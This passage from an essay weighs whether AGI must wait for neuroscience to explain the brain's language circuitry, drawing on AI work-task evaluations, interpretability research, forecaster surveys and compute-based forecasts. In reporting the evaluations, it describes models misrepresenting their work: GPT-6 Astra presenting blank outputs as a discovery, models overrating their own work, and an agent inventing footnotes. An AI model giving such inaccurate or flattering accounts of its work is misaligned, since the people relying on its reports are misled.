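On that measure, the models of late 2026 still fall short. The research group Epoch AI tests them on its own office tasks, such as planning research, analyzing data and designing charts, and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people.

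The October round shows more clearly what goes wrong. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as an important discovery about what the models could do. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's chart style to copy from but produced a chart too crowded to read.

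A score of 65 percent also means less than it may seem to, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it, and a person needs time to find the mistakes. But the scores are rising quickly. Fable 5.1 averaged 65 percent in October, and if the two rounds are comparable, its successor scored 17 points higher about a month later. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because the model usually did it acceptably on the first try.

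AI agents' scores on freelance work are lower but have also risen. The Remote Labor Index consists of real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of the model in Epoch's tests.

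People have started to call this profile "jagged". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher describes an example of this jaggedness from February 2026. He asked agents to copy an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. One agent resorted to reading the article from screenshots, and another invented the footnotes.

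The way developers train the models explains part of this. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so it can reward millions of correct attempts. Only people can judge whether a chart is clear or a research idea is worth pursuing, and they are slow and expensive. The same researcher gave this as a reason to expect slower progress in writing than in programming. It also fits the comparison between steam engines and reactors, since trial and error works well where developers can see which version is better.

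Byrnes thinks language models will never become AGI. He argues that they get most of their ability by turning text that people wrote directly into behavior, whereas the human species invented language, mathematics and industry with nobody to imitate. He also points out that people keep learning as they work, so spending six months on a problem changes them. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so whatever it works out has to fit in the text it can refer back to.

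The new proofs count against the part of this argument about imitation. The part about continued learning is harder to dismiss, and some of Epoch's results fit it, such as the failure to pick up a house style from examples. But if Byrnes is right, AGI still needs a better learning algorithm, perhaps one closer to the brain's. He has never thought that builders must first understand the circuits that the brain's algorithm produces. Most of the failures in Epoch's tests were also failures of judgment by systems that write good English. It's hard to see how a complete explanation of the brain's language circuitry would have helped GPT-6 Astra notice that its experiment was broken.

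## Attempts to explain the circuits inside language models

Language models give scientists a second set of language circuits to explain. A researcher can read every weight, record every unit while the model processes a sentence, change any number, and rerun the sentence from the same starting point. Nobody can do this with a brain. Jonas and Kording had similar access to their microprocessor but learned little from the standard tools of neuroscience. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have since built tools specifically for language models.

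Attempts to explain the circuits inside language models are still far from complete. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's developers don't understand how its models do most of what they do.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers call the units in a model's small networks neurons, although each one only adds up its inputs and puts out a single number. The obvious way to explain a network, finding out what each neuron responds to, often fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives examples from an image classifier, where one neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

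The usual explanation is that a network has to keep track of more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many of them. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | 1 | 0 |
| Question | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Animal | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so it looks meaningless by itself. The two neurons together identify each concept perfectly if only one is present. If a text is both plural and a question, the patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and each concept shows up at only half strength. With hundreds of neurons, the patterns interfere much less, so a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons if only a few are present at a time.

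To recover the concepts, researchers often train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the model's list of numbers as a sum of patterns from a long dictionary:

list of numbers ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + ... + *z*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a pattern, called a feature, and each *z* is the strength of that feature at the moment. Training makes the sum as close as possible to the original list while keeping all but a few dozen of the *z*'s at zero. Someone then labels a feature after looking at the texts in which it is active. In 2024 a team at Anthropic built a dictionary of 34 million features for one of its models. One of these features was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge.

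### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features doesn't explain how the model uses them. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced a method for following a calculation from the prompt to the answer, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic had released five months earlier. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". It might have combined two facts, or it might have memorized a similar sentence. The team investigated this in four steps:

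1. They trained a replacement for Haiku's small networks, with 30 million features in place of the original neurons.
2. They ran the prompt and recorded which features were active. They kept Haiku's own attention patterns and added corrections wherever the replacement differed from the original.
3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and dropped the weak connections.
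4. They grouped features with related meanings by hand, such as those connected with Texas.

In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features and the features for "capital" both promote the answer "Austin". Some Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, which is weaker evidence for memorization.

The diagram describes the replacement, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". A two-step process would produce that answer, which a memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't explain. Neuroscientists have done almost no experiments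 like this on human language.

The researchers had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only at the end of a line, but with the same method they found evidence that it sometimes plans ahead. Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the new line ended in "habit". When they inserted a planned word into 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70 percent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because their tools missed it.

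Their account of addition illustrates Turing's point about inferring a program from its behavior. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one set of features to estimate the total and another to work out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when the team asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as people learn to do at school.

### A quarter of the prompts

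Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said that even the successes they published captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the figure doesn't mean they had explained a quarter of Haiku. Their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even in simple cases.

The work is also slow. Anthropic estimated that it takes a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words. If a 30-word prompt takes three hours and the time grows in proportion to length, explaining a 3,000-word chain of reasoning would take 300 hours, or more than seven weeks of full-time work. Longer texts probably have more interactions to trace per word, which would make this an underestimate.

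### A circuit for "is" and "are"

Grammar may be easier to explain than reasoning. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examines how Pythia-1b, a small open model, makes a verb agree with its subject in sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is". The paper identifies a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, one of the many sets of attention scores the model calculates. Ten neurons become active when the subject is plural. The head carries this information to the end of the text, where the other eight neurons change the probabilities of "is" and "are".

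To test the circuit, the team measured how strongly the model preferred the correct verb:

gap = ln(probability of the correct verb / probability of the wrong verb)

The average gap was 3.48, which makes the correct verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. The researchers first replaced the circuit's activity with its average over many sentences, which erased its information about singular and plural, and the gap fell to 0.76. They then gave the circuit the activity it would have had if the subject were "keys", while the text still said "key". The gap reversed to −2.29. Changing the word itself to "keys" would have taken the gap to −3.48.

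share of the preference lost = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78 percent

share of a full reversal = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83 percent

The circuit did about as well on sentences from Wikipedia, and slightly better when a clause came between the subject and the verb, as in "The dog that chased the cats was tired."

Poeppel and Embick pointed out that even a complete recording of the brain would contain nothing marked "singular". The numbers inside Pythia aren't labelled either, yet researchers have found what encodes the distinction between singular and plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov found something similar using sparse autoencoders. When they removed the plural features from a plural subject, such as "men" in "the men in the park", a smaller Pythia model switched to singular verbs. Changing the singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular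 as the default. They got similar results in two larger models.

This suggests that grammar can in principle be connected to mechanism, but agreement is one of the easier cases. Yao and colleagues studied a single rule in English, chose some of the neurons by hand, and mainly explained how the subject's number reaches the verb. How the head picks out "key" rather than "cabinet" as the subject is a further question, and closer to what linguists mean by syntax.

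Their circuit also changed during training. Pythia-1b learned agreement in the first 2 percent of its training, at first using many more neurons and two different attention heads. The circuit later shrank and moved to another head, but the model's answers stayed about as accurate. The most important heads also shifted in ten versions of a smaller Pythia model trained from different random starting points. As with the lobsters, an explanation of the procedure may apply to many individuals even when a list of the parts does not.

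### Fluency without reasoning

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a newer tool from Anthropic called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the internal pattern that tends to make the model produce that word, immediately or later in the text. The researchers average this effect over a thousand prompts, so the pattern reflects a general tendency to use the word. They can then read off the words a model is close to using at any moment. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

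When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model could still parse its input and write fluently, but it was worse at complex reasoning. Roughly the reverse happened to the men with aphasia, who lost their grammar but could still do arithmetic. The model's result supports the idea that fluent language and reasoning are partly separate even in a system trained on text. But the patterns the model reasons with correspond to words it might say, whereas the human brain seems to do much of its reasoning outside the language network.

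The tool misses concepts that the model's vocabulary splits into several pieces, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the patterns to a "global workspace", a proposed system in the brain that shares information among many specialized processes. But it notes that the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back, while the model's patterns spread in a single pass through its layers.

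### Explanations by AI

If a few hours of human work per prompt is the bottleneck, AI might remove it. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 84 small circuits whose workings were already known. The agents looked at each component, guessed what it did, and ran experiments to check. The best agent identified the general role of 79 percent of the components, and another correctly described the whole circuit's task in 83 percent of cases. The agents' detailed descriptions of the components were weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1.

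These circuits had about two components on average, and the agents knew in advance which components to examine. The agents were usually good at forming hypotheses but less reliable at testing them. On a more realistic circuit, which adds three numbers in Meta's Llama-3-8B, the better of two agents correctly explained eight of ten components.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations with six analyses published by human experts. The agent looked competitive, but the model behind it had apparently memorized at least one of the analyses. Some of the human explanations were also doubtful. Experts had described one attention head as attending to the previous word, but in 150 other texts that Haklay and colleagues checked, it attended most strongly to that word only 42 percent of the time.

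It is also unclear how much the experiments help. Haklay and colleagues found that their agent did about as well as a model that read a fixed set of results and answered once. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) reported better explanations from agents that kept testing them, but their agents mostly explained single features rather than parts of a circuit. Companies have since released stronger models than the ones Khan and Haklay used, so these results probably understate what agents can do now. But GPT-6 Astra mistook blank answers for a discovery at Epoch, which suggests that agents are still weak at checking their results.

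### Doubts about the features

The most damaging criticism concerns the features themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) built artificial data from 3,200 chosen features and tested whether sparse autoencoders could find them. In the more realistic version, all four designs reproduced the data fairly well, accounting for 71 percent of its variation, but three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth found 43 percent.

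The team then trained sparse autoencoders on real language models, with part of each autoencoder fixed at random values or kept close to them. These autoencoders should have been much worse than normal ones, but they scored 0.87 to the normal ones' 0.90 on a test of how easily their features could be interpreted. On a test of whether changing a feature has the intended effect on the model, they scored 0.73 to the normal ones' 0.72. A sensible label, or even a successful intervention, is therefore weaker evidence that a feature is real than it seems.

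This criticism affects some results more than others. Yao and colleagues worked with the model's own neurons, so their circuit doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder finding the right features. Solinsky and Pakhomov used the design that did best in the artificial test. Lindsey and colleagues rely more on learned features, and they acknowledge that some indirect steps in their diagrams may not exist in Haiku. The Texas experiment is still fairly convincing because the swap produced a specific answer that they could predict.

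Some of the other difficulties would remain even with perfect features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network can contain information without using it. Removing a component can also mislead researchers, because later parts of a language model sometimes make up for the loss. Songbirds show a similar effect. If researchers briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Someone who saw only the first experiment might conclude that the bird can't sing without that region.

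### What the models suggest about the brain

The history of these models is further evidence against the claim that artificial general intelligence has to wait for an understanding of the brain's language circuitry. Anthropic released Haiku before anyone could explain how it names a state capital. The Pythia models came out in 2023, and Yao and colleagues published their circuit for agreement in 2026. In both cases the developers knew the learning algorithm but did not understand the network it produced.

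A defender of the claim could reply that this ignorance keeps today's models short of AGI. Understanding a model can help improve it. The Jacobian lens suggested that a model reasons with words it might say later, so Anthropic's researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior also improved when nobody interrupted. But the idea for this training came from studying a language model, so it gives AI developers no reason to wait for neuroscientists.

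The same research gives some support to the claim that understanding the brain's language circuitry will take centuries. Lindsey and colleagues ran 10,000 addition problems to see what a feature in Haiku responded to, while Leonard's patients heard only 110 sentences. If researchers with complete access to a model can satisfactorily explain how it handles only about a quarter of the short prompts they try, they will probably take much longer to explain the brain with the instruments they have. Better electrodes would not fix the problems that Hu and colleagues describe, because those problems arise even when researchers can record everything.

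It is hard to say how much longer the brain's language circuits will take to explain, because they are harder to study than a language model's in some ways and easier in others. A biological neuron is far more complicated than an artificial one, and Solinsky and Pakhomov cite work in which simulating one biological neuron took about 1,000 artificial ones. On the other hand, a language model stores its grammar in the same weights as its knowledge of history, law and programming, while the brain's language network is largely separate from the areas for arithmetic and logic. Neuroscientists can also keep studying the same kind of brain for centuries, while interpretability researchers get a new generation of models every few months and have to check whether old findings still apply.

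The field is also young. Anthropic published its first mathematical framework for transformer circuits in December 2021 and its first large study of sparse autoencoders, on a one-layer model, in October 2023. The estimate of a quarter dates from March 2025 and describes one early method, so it does not establish a limit on what people can explain.

Progress on the models could also speed up work on the brain. Lepori and colleagues already use sparse features to interpret brain recordings, and a circuit in a model can suggest what to look for in a person. For example, neuroscientists could test whether the brain also marks plurals and treats singular as the default. Hu and colleagues stress that confirming this would require independent evidence from brains, because a model may do the same job differently.

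## Surveys and forecasts

Nobody seems to have surveyed neuroscientists about when they will understand the brain's language circuitry. The closest substitute is a question about whole brain emulation (copying a brain into software), which mind uploading would require. For more than a decade, by contrast, AI researchers have answered survey questions about when AGI will arrive.

### When neuroscientists expect a copied brain

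Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 279 came from the programs of a conference on computational neuroscience, and the other 33 were specialists in how the brain stores memories. The survey described an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that its behavior is indistinguishable from the original's. It asked for the years by which respondents were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human. The median answers were:

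| Animal | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The typical respondent expected a human emulation in about a century, which is sooner than "centuries", and saw some chance of one within fifty years. The 90 percent date for humans is less informative because respondents had to round to the nearest year on a list that ended with 2150, 2200 and "Never". Someone who expected an emulation in 2400 would have had to choose 2200.

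Respondents expected the worm's 302 neurons to take until 2045, nearly sixty years after biologists published the wiring map, but allowed only another 80 years for a brain with 285 million times as many neurons. They seem to have thought that finding a method that works at all would be a large part of the job.

Only 7 percent of the conference group and 12 percent of the memory specialists replied, but the invitation said only that the survey was about memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to take part. Some respondents called their own answers "wild speculation". About 70 percent thought that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons are connected and how strongly, but respondents disagreed about which details of those connections an emulation would have to copy. The median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that a well-preserved dead brain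 would contain enough information for an emulation that reproduced the animal's memories. The median rose to 62 percent if scientists could also record from the same brain while it was alive. This fits the worm experiments, where the wiring alone predicted the signals badly.

An emulation is also different from an explanation. *Biostasis*, a review of research on preserving people for possible revival, distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces a system's internal causal processes, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. Neither requires anyone to understand the system. An engineer can copy a language model in minutes and run the copy, although nobody can explain most of what it does. A team might copy a brain part by part and still not know how it combines words into sentences. Explanation could also come first. Abramovich Krasa and colleagues did not need an emulation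 to find how the brain combines consonants in a planned word.

The 2125 date is therefore a rough guide to when neuroscientists might be able to study an emulated human brain as freely as interpretability researchers now study language models. An understanding of language could come earlier or later. If an emulation arrived first, it would refute the claim that artificial general intelligence has to wait for that understanding, because a copy of a person could do a person's intellectual work.

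### When AI researchers expect AGI

Good surveys of AI researchers have always pointed to artificial general intelligence within decades rather than centuries. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that began around 2012. Respondents gave the year by which they thought high-level machine intelligence had a 50 percent chance of existing, and they could choose any year up to 5000 or "never". The median answer was 2040. The mean was 2081, because a few people chose very distant years and nobody could choose a year in the past to balance them.

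According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median forecast for AGI was 2060 in a large 2022 survey and 2047 in a similar one in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the 13-year shift suggests that respondents were reacting to the news. The wording of the question mattered even more. When the 2023 survey asked about the "full automation of labor" instead, the median was more than 69 years later, in the 2110s.

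Newer forecasts are mostly earlier:

- Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from its users, gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033 as of February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Its median had once been 50 years away.
- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, asked when AI would succeed four times in five on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. Superforecasters, who have good records on other kinds of prediction, said 2028.

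The eight-hour task is a much lower standard than AGI, and AI may already have met it, earlier than the experts forecast. By December 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though possibly less than 80% of the time.

Skeptics more often cite a survey in a March 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76 percent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, 67 percent of them academics and 19 percent from companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

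That result gives little support to the argument that AGI must wait centuries for neuroscience. The question covered only one route to AGI and gave no date, so a respondent could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected a new approach to succeed by 2035. The doubters also didn't necessarily think that what was missing would come from neuroscience. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that over 60 percent saw an important role for symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic. These methods come from mathematics and computer science, and using them doesn't require knowledge of the brain. The respondents also answered before the proofs of 2026, which might have changed some minds.

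Wording can also mislead the people who run a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 percent chance, but it had asked the experts what share of the panel would later say that the scenario best matched events. An expert could be sure that progress would be moderate and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. It corrected its report after a reader pointed this out, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

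### How accurate forecasters have been

No one has a track record of forecasting AGI, because it hasn't arrived yet. Forecasters have made large errors in both directions on related questions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an AI about a 2 percent chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it about 9 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025.

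Short-term accuracy doesn't show whose AGI dates to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later predicted 2025's results slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. One reason short-term accuracy doesn't settle the question may be that the two groups agree about test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Someone can correctly predict that a model will pass an exam and still think AGI is thirty years away.

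These errors are a good reason for wide uncertainty, but they don't favor "centuries" over "soon", because the people who expect centuries have no better record.

### The brain as a measure of computing power

Some forecasts use estimates of the brain's computing power, rather than opinions, to predict when machines will match it. Forecasters need only a rough figure for the brain's computing speed and don't need to know how any of its circuits work. This approach allows a different argument for a long wait, that AGI is far off because the brain is too powerful to match, whether or not anyone understands it.

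Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, made that argument. Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher, pointed out that a neuron's branches can produce electrical spikes of their own and so process signals before they reach the cell body. He compared a single neuron to a whole artificial network, and estimated that the brain performs at least 10^21 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 0.58 × 10^15 on a test he considered realistic. It would need to double its speed about 21 times to catch up:

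year = 2015 + 21 × (years per doubling)

With a doubling time of 1.8 years, the long-run average, his estimate is 2053. With a doubling time of three years, which he thought more likely because data transfer between chips improves slowly, it is 2078. He considered dates after 2080 more realistic because his estimate left out many processes inside the cell. In a comment under the post, he put AGI at least a century away.

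Dettmers also defended something like the dependence claim. He called it naive to expect algorithms better than the brain's when nobody understands how the brain learns. He accepted that aircraft are simpler than birds, but said the real question was which details matter.

Byrnes replied in 2021 with *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"*. His main objection was that Dettmers had multiplied numbers he should have added. The largest cells in the estimate are the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, to which Dettmers gave about 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites with ten branches each. His method in effect pairs every synapse with every branch:

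100,000 × 10,000 = 1 billion pairs

But most synapses are nowhere near most branches. A program could calculate what happens at each synapse, combine the results on each branch, and then combine the branches:

100,000 + 10,000 = 110,000 steps

That is about 9,000 times less work. Dettmers had also paired up moments in time in a similar way, and most synapses are silent at any given moment. Altogether, Byrnes thought the estimate was about 50,000 times too high. He deferred to a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy rather than offer his own figure. Carlsmith thought that 10^15 operations per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and that more than 10^21 was unlikely to be needed. In a note added to *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"* in December 2025, Byrnes disowned many details of his introduction but said he was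 more confident than ever in his criticism of Dettmers's estimate.

Dettmers was right that neurons are complicated, since imitating one can take about 1,000 artificial neurons, in seven layers according to Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power*. But imitating a part can take much more computation than the part itself contributes. A computer may need thousands of operations to simulate the voltages in one transistor, which contributes only a fraction of one operation to the chip. Applying Dettmers' estimate to language is also a problem because, by his account, nearly all of the 10^21 operations take place in the cerebellum, and people can talk without a cerebellum.

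Dettmers' hardware forecast has had mixed results. On the test he used, the fastest supercomputer of 2025 was about 30 times faster than the one of 2015. At that rate, a doubling every two years, supercomputers would reach his figure in the late 2050s. But he expected AI programs to run even less efficiently than that test, and they have run more efficiently. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second at its peak, and Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 of them at around 40 percent of peak speed. The largest data centers now have the equivalent of roughly a million such chips. If a program ran all of them at 40 percent of peak speed, it would perform 4 × 10^20 operations per second. That is within a factor of three of Dettmers' figure, some fifty years before 2078.

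Dettmers still thinks AGI is out of reach, but for a different reason. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that computation is a physical process and that chips' performance per dollar has nearly stopped improving. As transistors shrink, the cost of calculation falls, but the cost of moving data to where it is processed does not fall as fast. Each equal step of progress therefore costs several times more than the last, and he saw "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes a reply by Dan Fu, a vice president at the company, who says that developers use existing chips far below their capacity and that better software could bring another tenfold improvement. Together AI sells computing for AI, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

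One of Dettmers' two years has passed. His suggestion that progress might be plateauing is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs of 2026. The limit he describes could still arrive in 2027 or later, but it would be a limit on chips and no evidence that engineers have to understand the brain.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. She asked how much computing it would take to train an AGI, and when a company could afford that much. Because nobody knew how much it would take, she averaged several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisited the forecast in February 2026.

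The simplest anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. With Carlsmith's figure and a billion seconds, or about 32 years, it comes to:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

OpenAI had used about 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, so training runs were already close to this anchor in 2020. Cotra gave more weight to higher anchors, on the reasonable view that artificial networks need much more experience than people do. The highest anchor was the total computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals that have ever lived, since it took evolution that much trial and error to produce a human brain.

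For the second question, Cotra estimated how fast "effective" computing grows, meaning raw computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Her forecast centered on the 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI that speeds up AI research, and got 2043.

Both forecasters were nearly right about how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, but wrong about how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra relied mainly on one study of programs that recognize objects in photographs, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years. She then assumed slower progress for AGI, about 30 percent a year, and admitted that she had spent less time on this than on any other part of her forecast. Astral Codex Ten puts the real figure at about 200 percent a year and explains that researchers improve faster on hard problems where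 easy gains remain. At that rate, effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. If AGI needs 10^12 times the effective computing of 2020:

years at 3.6-fold = 12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6

years at 10.7-fold = 12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 11.7

The first gives about 2042 and the second about 2032. John Crox put the corrected growth rates into Davidson's full model in 2025 and got 2030.

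By the same arithmetic, the brain's complexity has little effect on such a forecast. Suppose Dettmers was right, and the brain computes a million times faster than Carlsmith's figure. If the training requirement also rises a millionfold, AGI arrives about 6 years later at the faster growth rate and 11 years later at the slower one. If a larger network also needs a million times as much training data, the delay doubles to about 12 or 22 years. In this kind of model, the wait lasts centuries only if growth nearly stops. Even if raw computing stopped growing, algorithms that kept improving threefold a year would offset this trillionfold increase in about 25 years (12 / log₁₀(3)), although researchers would find better algorithms more slowly without new computers for their experiments.

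A serious weakness of the model is that nobody knows whether any amount of computing is enough for AGI. Language models passed the lifetime anchor's 10^24 operations long ago without becoming AGI. Such forecasts are also fragile. In Cotra's, one badly estimated number moved the answer by about twenty years, and her model gave less than a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

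### Combining the claims

Someone's forecast for AGI depends on how seriously they take the dependence claim, and a short formula shows by how much. Let *d* be the probability that the dependence claim is true. Let *b* be the chance of AGI within ten years if the claim is false, and *u* the chance if it is true. Then:

chance of AGI within ten years = (1 − *d*) × *b* + *d* × *u*

In the illustrative numbers below, *b* is 50 percent, and *u* is 1 percent because AGI would then have to wait for neuroscientists to finish.

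| Probability of the dependence claim | Calculation | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 | 6 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 | 26 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.01 | 45 percent |

The timing claim affects only *u*. If neuroscience moved so fast that *u* was 20 percent, the first row would rise from 6 to 23 percent, but the last would rise only from 45 to 47. Whether the work on the brain takes decades or centuries therefore matters a lot to someone who thinks AGI depends on it, but very little to someone who doesn't.

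By the same formula, anyone who gives AGI a 50 percent chance within ten years, and accepts 1 percent for *u*, can't consistently put the dependence claim above about 51 percent, even if they are certain that AGI would otherwise arrive in time. The Metaculus forecast of 2033 implies a limit at least that low. A person can also reject the dependence claim and still expect a long wait. With *d* at 10 percent, an overall chance of 5 percent requires a *b* of about 5 percent, which would need other support, such as Dettmers' argument about chips or the AAAI respondents' doubts about current methods.

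### Could AI shorten the centuries?

Most estimates of how long neuroscience will take assume that people do the work at roughly today's pace. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could speed it up. He imagined millions of copies of systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, all working at once, and forecast that they might achieve in five to ten years what human biologists, including neuroscientists, would have achieved in fifty to a hundred. His main reason was that much of biology's progress comes from a small number of discoveries, often new tools for measuring or altering cells, and that a shortage of talented people, rather than luck or money, limits how often these happen.

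Amodei also listed what intelligence can't speed up, such as the growth of cells and animals, and the laws that protect people in medical trials. Such limits matter more as everything else gets faster:

new time = old time × (share that AI can't speed up + remaining share / speedup)

Suppose the work would take 200 years without AI, and AI makes the parts it can speed up ten times faster. If AI can speed up everything, the work takes 20 years. If a tenth of the work has to proceed at the old pace, it takes 200 × (0.1 + 0.9/10) = 38 years. If half does, it takes 110 years, and even infinitely fast AI could not bring that below 100.

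The evidence from 2026 is strongest for work that needs no experiments. OpenAI's models took hours to settle mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The comparable work in neuroscience is inventing theories of how the brain combines words and calculating which recordings would distinguish between those theories. But Epoch AI and Khan and colleagues found that AI agents are still weak at checking their results. The 2026 models therefore look more like very fast assistants than like the scientists Amodei described.

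AlphaFold 2 succeeded partly because its developers could train it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over the previous half century. Neuroscience has no comparable dataset on how the brain processes sentences, only small studies in which patients with different disorders did different tasks.

More data has to come from living people, and AI helps least with collecting it. AI could choose the most informative sentences for the few minutes a surgeon allows, so that one session might yield as much information as several do now. It can't create more patients or relax the medical limits on where electrodes go. A safer electrode would help a great deal, but a trial would have to run for five years to show whether it damages the brain over that time.

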